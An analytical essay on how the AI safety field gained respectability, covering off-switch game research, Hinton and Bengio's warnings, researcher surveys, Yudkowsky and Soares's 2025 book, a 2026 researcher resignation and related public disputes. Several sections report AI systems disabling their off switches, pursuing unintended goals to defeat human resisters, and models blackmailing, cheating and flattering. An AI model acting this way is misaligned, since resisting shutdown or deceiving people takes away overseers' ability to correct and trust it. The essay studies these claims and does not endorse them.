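Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley properly credited Soares and colleagues as the source of the shutdown problem and discussed their results. Yudkowsky's name appears only in the list of references, as the last of four authors. Their paper opens with Alan Turing, who suggested in a 1951 broadcast that people might keep machines in a subservient position by turning off the power at strategic moments. Citing Turing gave the problem a more respectable ancestry, much as citing Richard Feynman did for nanotechnology, but Turing really had raised the problem first.

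Contact also continued in both directions. MIRI's website hosts the slides of Hadfield-Menell's talk *The Off Switch*. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to other kinds of belief and irrationality. The paper grew out of a workshop in a programme that MIRI supported, and an Australian public grant helped to pay for it.

Accounts for a wider audience have been less careful about credit. *Community Perspective*, a profile of Hadfield-Menell by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, credits the 2017 paper with proving an idea "long hypothesized in the AI literature", that a machine will tend to disable its own off switch. MIRI's paper had proved a version of this two years earlier.

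Specialists still discuss the MIRI paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced it as a contribution to "Friendly AI research". Few academics adopted that label, but they did adopt the term "corrigibility". Carey and Everitt (2023) discussed the paper in *Human Control*, presented at an established conference on uncertainty in AI. Nayebi (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University, began a workshop paper by restating MIRI's five requirements, with credit. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also credits MIRI, and says researchers have since made little progress on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

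*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber and colleagues, 2025) extends the game to cases in which the human and the machine know different things. Letting them communicate a little can make the machine defer less to the human, even though it reduces the gap in what they know.

### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton and Bengio were better placed than anyone before them to make the warning respectable. With LeCun they had won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for the deep learning methods behind modern AI. In March 2023 Bengio signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May both signed the non-profit Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

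The statement restored what the 2015 letter had left out. It did not explain how the catastrophe would happen, propose a research programme or credit anyone. This let people who disagreed about almost everything else sign it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Hinton and Bengio were won over mainly by the performance of the systems they had helped to make possible, rather than by an earlier sponsor. Both had known of the issue since at least the 2015 letter. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Bengio told the US Senate in July 2023 that he had shortened his forecast from between a few decades and a century to possibly a few years.

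Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had the same evidence as they did but continued to call fears about advanced AI exaggerated. Someone who deferred to the three winners would have found that two of them held these fears and one did not.

### What machine learning researchers liked to read

If respectable authors make an argument more persuasive, researchers should prefer their versions of it. Vael Gates and Collin Burns tested something close to this in a small pilot study published in December 2022, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* Twenty-eight researchers who had published at major machine learning conferences read introductions to AI risk and rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

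Participants generally preferred technical pieces written for a machine learning audience, usually by machine learning researchers, and disliked more philosophical ones. Their favourite was a series of blog posts by Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", followed by a talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman, a specialist in language processing. Pieces by John Schulman of OpenAI and Richard Ngo ranked in the middle. The two least popular pieces were by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who both worked at Open Philanthropy.

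The study can't separate the effect of the author from the effect of the style, because the machine learning researchers had also written the more technical pieces. Steinhardt's posts may have done well because readers respected a professor, because the posts began from familiar facts about neural networks, or because they required readers to accept less. To tell which, researchers would have to show readers the same text under different names, as economists did with the manuscript by a Nobel laureate and a junior colleague. The selection contained nothing by Yudkowsky or Bostrom, so the study offers no direct evidence about either man's reputation.

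Some people in the field have reached similar conclusions about style. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The experts most often said, when asked about the movement's mistakes, that it had relied too much on theoretical arguments, been too insular and put people off with strange or extreme views. Several criticised MIRI, but none of its staff was available to reply.

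### Before and after ChatGPT

A simpler explanation for the field's new respectability is that AI became impressive. On this view, Bostrom, Russell and others made the arguments early, but computer scientists would have taken them seriously anyway once they saw what AI could do.

The best evidence comes from surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues ran them for AI Impacts, a group that, according to Ough, grew out of a project at Bostrom's institute. The 2022 survey ended that summer, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and the next took place in autumn 2023.

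| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Year by which human-level AI was as likely as not | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Thought society should give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Thought Russell's argument raised a very important problem, or one of the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

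Advances in AI capability do not fully explain the growth in concern about safety, because that concern did not rise along with expectations of rapid progress. Between 2016 and 2022, support for safety research rose by 20 percentage points while the forecast date hardly moved. After ChatGPT, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier, but support for safety research stayed where it was.

The timing fits the idea that sponsors and their arguments changed opinions before 2022, but doesn't prove it. Researchers also saw programs master Go and write fluent text in those years, which might have worried them without changing their forecasts. The surveys reached different people, too. In 2022 only about 17% of those invited replied, and researchers who care about the subject may be more likely to reply.

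After ChatGPT, people clearly acted on such opinions more openly. Hinton and Bengio gave their warnings, governments set up safety institutes, and students began to compete for places. A researcher can say in an anonymous survey that a problem is important and still advise a student not to work on it, which could explain why the surveys seem to contradict David Krueger's remark that most academics saw the subject as fringe.

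Research output doesn't seem to have grown steadily under the sponsors either. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of research on the safety of transformative AI, recorded a fall in technical work in 2020, four years after Russell's centre was founded. Universities now publish a great deal. ETO's *AI safety*, a research almanac, credits Carnegie Mellon with 646 articles for 2019 to 2024, Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588 and Berkeley with 412. Totals this large probably include a lot of work on reliability and bias that Yudkowsky did not influence.

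Capable AI also moved the centre of the research away from universities. In the early 2010s DeepMind offered people who worried about advanced AI more money and freedom than a university department could. A frontier model now needs more than 100,000 specialised chips, far beyond any university's budget. Company researchers have the best access to such models but are not always free to publish. Transformer reports that DeepMind and OpenAI tightened their controls on publication from about 2022. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering. A post at a famous laboratory signals acceptance, but research that goes through such a review is less independent.

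Neither academic standing nor better machines alone explains well how the field formed. In the 1960s Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had standing but no capable machines, and no field formed. When machines improved, researchers who became worried already had a vocabulary, a centre at Berkeley and a list of experiments to draw on. Without those, they would probably have reached many of the same ideas, but later.

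Acceptance of AI safety concerns has also spread further than knowledge of the arguments for them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts by Severin Field, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because reading the arguments worried people, or because people who were already worried were more willing to read them.

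### Why Oxford closed the institute

In late 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped Bostrom's institute, which it housed, from hiring. By then the institute was larger and more famous than the faculty, and most of its staff were not philosophers. A former assistant director told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Martin's gift had put the institute in the faculty but had not won the philosophers' respect for its work.

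The university and the institute both made their relationship worse. Sandberg reported that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. But a former senior colleague wrote that being uncooperative had badly hurt the institute, and another resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom's management.

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish a racist email he had sent to the Extropians in 1996. He released it himself with an apology, which some of his staff thought inadequate. Oxford suspended him during an investigation. In August it concluded that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere.

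The university closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Bostrom says officials told him that Oxford lacked the capacity to manage it and that the email was not a factor in the decision. The university has not contradicted this. In its public statement, it gave no reason for the closure but praised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field". Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that much of the institute's work was of low quality.

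Bostrom's institute closed a year after Hinton and Bengio had given their warnings, so it is hard to blame the closure on its subject. Its ideas had spread well beyond Oxford. Christiano and Jan Leike had spent time at the institute before they helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback that most chatbots now depend on. Other former staff had gone to AI companies, think tanks and governments. A second Oxford institute with many of the same interests, the Global Priorities Institute, stayed open after Bostrom's closed. Ough describes it as "less zany" and easier for academics to recognise as one of their own. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with entirely new staff.

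## AI safety: public disputes about the founder and the rationalist community

Until 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky's reputation mattered mostly to donors, AI researchers and readers of LessWrong. That year he wrote an article for *Time* arguing that governments should stop large AI training runs worldwide. In its most quoted passage, he wrote that nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to stop them. He has also argued for bombing data centres if a rogue nation tries to build superhuman AI in defiance of an international agreement, according to a New York Times profile reprinted as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*.

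Computer scientists could assess whether a machine would resist being switched off, but neither they nor Yudkowsky had special expertise in treaties or nuclear deterrence. Readers of the article therefore had to evaluate his political judgement as well as his argument about machines.

### The 2025 book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short version of their case written for the general public. It reached the New York Times bestseller list, and the actor Stephen Fry and the musician Grimes endorsed it.

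Yudkowsky at first refused to be profiled, because he thinks rational people should care about ideas and not personalities. But he prepared for the publicity by cutting his long beard short and replacing his golden top hat with a newsboy cap, which he described as "a result of observer feedback". He also took an erotic fantasy novel of his off Amazon after a fan suggested that it might put readers off.

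Engineers build a large AI model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can read those numbers to find out what the model will do. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a machine to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, and that these will differ from the goals its makers intended. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who survived and reproduced but left them craving ice cream. In their view, a machine much more intelligent than humanity would pursue those goals, defeat anyone who resisted and leave no survivors. Engineers could test their safety methods only on machines too weak to win, and the methods would then have to work the first time on a machine strong enough to win. The book therefore calls for a treaty to stop research that could lead to such a machine.

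### Reviews of the argument and of the author

Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The questions are how hard it is to give a machine the right goals, whether a machine with the wrong goals would win, and what would happen before anyone built one. On the first, Kraus notes that evolution, unlike AI training, had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes. On the second, Kraus argues that a hostile machine might face better security, constant monitoring and billions of other AI agents. On the third, people might demand regulation after smaller disasters. Kraus thinks the book never makes clear why there should be a sharp break between machines weak enough to study and machines too strong to stop, but adds that it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

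The founders of the AI company Mechanize were harsher. They have an interest in the outcome, since critics tell them their own work will destroy the world. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make three main objections:

- Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain little of what its brain learns. AI training adjusts every number in the network directly, so the result should follow the training much more closely.
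- The book's examples of AI misbehaviour, such as blackmail, cheating and flattery, look human rather than alien.
- Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behaviour as support for their theory but don't count good behaviour against it, so no test on existing models could prove them wrong.

The first objection is the strongest of the three, because the book relies heavily on the comparison with evolution. The second is weaker, since a machine with human vices and superhuman abilities could still be a catastrophe. The third is fair, although more evidence has appeared since. In September 2026, OpenAI announced six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models (PBS News, *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns*, 2026). These cases show that training can go wrong, but not that it produces alien goals.

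Barnett and his co-founders compare the book's method to theology but warn that dismissing its authors as religious leaders would be unfair. Watkins (2025) is less careful in the New Statesman review *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, writing that Yudkowsky is "not a serious person" and that the book is really about his fear of death. Watkins admits to not knowing whether AI will kill everyone, so the review leaves the book's main claim unanswered. Watkins also refers to Yudkowsky's earlier talk of "nuclear strikes on data centres". The *Time* passage, though alarming, asked countries to accept some risk of nuclear war but did not ask them to start one.

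### Sanders and Coxon

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders posted a video on X about a trip to Silicon Valley, where he had asked "some of the leading AI experts" whether humanity was in danger. The video featured Yudkowsky, who has no degree. A hostile newsletter essay, *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* by Gyges (2026), reproduces the post and asserts that Yudkowsky is advising Sanders on policy. The post shows only that Sanders consulted him and willingly publicized it.

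Six months later, Jacob Coxon attracted far more attention, though he was much less famous. Coxon, aged 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage that gives a language model most of its abilities. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade.

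Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The software blogger paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

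Coxon was neither an outsider nor especially eminent. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher", according to ChinaTechNews' *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026). He had discovered AI safety at school through Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which presents the academic version of the argument about AI risk. Paddo estimates that Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's 2024 thread on leaving OpenAI. Leike had jointly led a major safety team there, so seniority doesn't explain the difference. By the time Coxon posted, AI had become much more powerful, and this time senior colleagues agreed in public.

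Several critics responded to Coxon. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do about the danger. Security experts interviewed in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* argued that the incidents already on record justified tighter oversight, not panic. The science writer Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, rejected the idea as a story imposed by the AI industry.

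### The backlash

Others attacked the people giving the warnings. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from Twitter (now X) and sort them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common just after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, though some had no known ties.

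Johnston searched for posts that made these attacks and did not count opposing posts in the same way, so the figures can't show which side campaigned harder. Amodei's essay calling for slower development, published at about that time, may also have provoked some of the posts. But the hostility did reach the White House, which reposted a message calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump dismissed fears of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

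Some early supporters have also changed sides. Watkins notes that Peter Thiel, who helped fund Yudkowsky's institute in the 2000s, has since said that regulating AI "hastens the antichrist".

Longer essays made the case more carefully. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, argues that the public can't weigh the warnings about AI without knowing who is giving them. Duncan writes that the loudest warnings come from a 25-year-old internet subculture whose members now work in AI companies, safety institutes and the foundations that fund them. The essay covers the community's rituals, workshops, relationships and politics, including a December 2025 ceremony in Berkeley where nearly 500 people, some from organisations building AI or trying to contain it, listened to a choir and contemplated the end of humanity. Kleske (2026), in *Rationalists*, also traces the leading AI companies to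 this subculture and criticises its institutions for failures of accountability.

### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and popular author, had criticised the community for years. In a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that people worried about AI shared "a bad epistemic habit" with the rationalists. He said both groups began with a couple of assumptions and built a long chain of abstract reasoning on them, adding one dubious assumption after another.

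This is a reasonable worry about any long argument. If a conclusion needs five steps, each with an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, there is a 33% chance that all five are right. With ten steps, the chance falls to 11%. But a reader can examine the steps without deciding whether the author has bad habits, and even an 11% chance of extinction would be very serious.

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and probably the community's best-known blogger after Yudkowsky, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people feared AI because they were male, that their unconventional lives made them untrustworthy, and that they should be laughed out of the room.

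In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate, writing that such debates reward clever insults and reduce a complicated issue to two sides. He praised Alexander's integrity, denied ever calling him names, and distinguished attacking an idea from attacking a person. He still thought most of the disaster scenarios were preposterous. He argued, among other things, that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn some facts only by observation and experiment.

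Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his case needed only the common-sense claim that models become more intelligent with each generation and will eventually surpass people. Models that are better at translation also tend to be better at poetry and forecasting, just as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Alexander listed occasions since 2019 when Pinker had doubted that AI would improve much, and said that an OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics. He called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable.

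The list of failed predictions is a fair reason to discount Pinker's forecasts of what AI will be unable to do. Alexander's evidence also supports the view that intelligence can rise across many skills at once. It is a much weaker answer to the point about experiments, because a machine that reasons brilliantly might still have to wait for laboratory results before it could build a weapon. Kraus had made a similar objection to the book.

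In November, Pinker questioned Alexander's forecasts in turn. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins with "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander helped to write, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, and that 2027, the authors' most likely year, was about six weeks away. The point about timing is a little unfair, since the passage he quotes sets the killing in mid-2030.

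Pinker also dismissed such probabilities as "moods with decimal points". Robbins (2026) quotes the phrase in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard written in the novelist's voice, and observes that both men consider AI dangerous and want it regulated. Pinker thinks people are protected because AI depends on them for chips and electricity, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. If alignment research falls short, Alexander favors a permanent ban on machines smarter than humans.

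### When a founder's character is relevant

A person's character matters when readers have to take a claim on trust, such as a report of what happens inside a company, a judgement about which policy to adopt, or a forecast whose probability nobody can derive from the published reasons. Honesty, bias and past mistakes all affect how far readers should trust such claims. If the whole argument is on the page, readers can check it themselves, and the author's private life doesn't affect whether its steps are valid.

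A hypothetical example shows how much trust can matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and each insider has an 80% chance of raising the alarm if it is real and a 40% chance if it is not. One alarm raises the reader's estimate to 18%, and five independent alarms raise it to 78%. But if the five insiders are friends who all adopted the opinion from the same source, their alarms provide little more evidence than one. If they would have raised the alarm whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should stay at 10%.

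This is why part of Duncan's attack succeeds. Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese version of the essay with a summary, reports its conclusion that the people who evaluate AI systems and the people who build them belong to the same core circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances. Duncan proposes compulsory disclosure of interests, independent replication and outside supervision, all of which would make readers less dependent on anyone's character. The choir and the candlelight are irrelevant both to this charge and to the earlier one that the field is insular. The earlier charge concerned the quality of the field's research, whereas this one concerns how many independent witnesses the public has.

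Duncan's argument applies less well to Coxon. Coxon reported what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger confirmed his report. By Duncan's own account, Coxon also gave up company shares that he would have received two months later. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that his colleagues are right.

Gyges's attack mostly fails because it treats the field's origin as a reason to dismiss everyone in it. Gyges calls everyone in AI safety outside Yudkowsky's circle "a smokescreen" for it and concludes that "these people shouldn't make policy". But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio reached their own conclusions from the performance of systems they had helped to make possible, and anyone can check the proofs about off switches. A senator choosing an adviser may still reasonably care about character, and about whether someone who would risk a nuclear exchange has good judgement. One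 of Gyges's own examples shows that people can judge Yudkowsky's arguments separately from his community's way of life. A senior OpenAI employee who posts as Roon mocked that way of life and said it made Yudkowsky's circle hard to take seriously, but also said of Yudkowsky, "when he says something I take it quite seriously".

Yudkowsky's defence, that people should judge ideas and not personalities, is right about most of the book. A reader can compare evolution with AI training without knowing anything about his hats or his fiction. The defence doesn't apply to the 99.5% chance of being killed by AI that he gave the Times columnist Kevin Roose when they first met. No calculation in the book produces that number, so anyone who accepts it is trusting his judgement. He has since told Roose that people should stop making up such numbers.

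Alexander offers a different defence in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), which answers the claim that AI companies invented the danger to raise their share prices or get rivals banned. He points out that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

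This is a good answer to an accusation about motives because it adds the views of people who have less to gain. But the respondents gave forecasts, which were no easier to check than Alexander's own.

### Whom the public believes

The polls that followed Coxon's resignation measured worry about AI, not trust in particular people warning about it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% held that view. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most respondents wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, so many more people shared Yudkowsky's concern than supported his remedy.

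Democrats were also more worried than Republicans. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The attacks on "woke" safety advocates might have widened this gap, but Republicans may already have been less worried.

YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) comes closest to asking about messengers. It asked about company leaders in November but didn't compare them with professors, former employees or Yudkowsky. A proper test would show people the same warning under several names and include a version that describes the author's community, because the essays claim that this information should change readers' minds.

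### Effects on laws, grants and jobs

Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggests that AI gained more prominence among voters in one week than in the previous year. According to Duncan, more than two dozen members of Congress said something had to be done. The White House's hostility may have worked against them, much as ridicule about UFOs worked against James McDonald's warning about ozone. However, none of these accounts identifies a bill that passed or failed because of a dispute about Yudkowsky or the rationalists.

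The change in the companies' public position is also hard to attribute. After Coxon resigned, Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all endorsed creating ways to pace AI development. But more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed the same idea in July, before Coxon's posts and the backlash.

There is even less evidence about whether the attacks affected funding or recruitment. The essays and news reports name no funder that withdrew a grant or employer that changed its hiring as a result. A researcher who decided not to apply for a job in AI safety because of the community's reputation would not appear in them.
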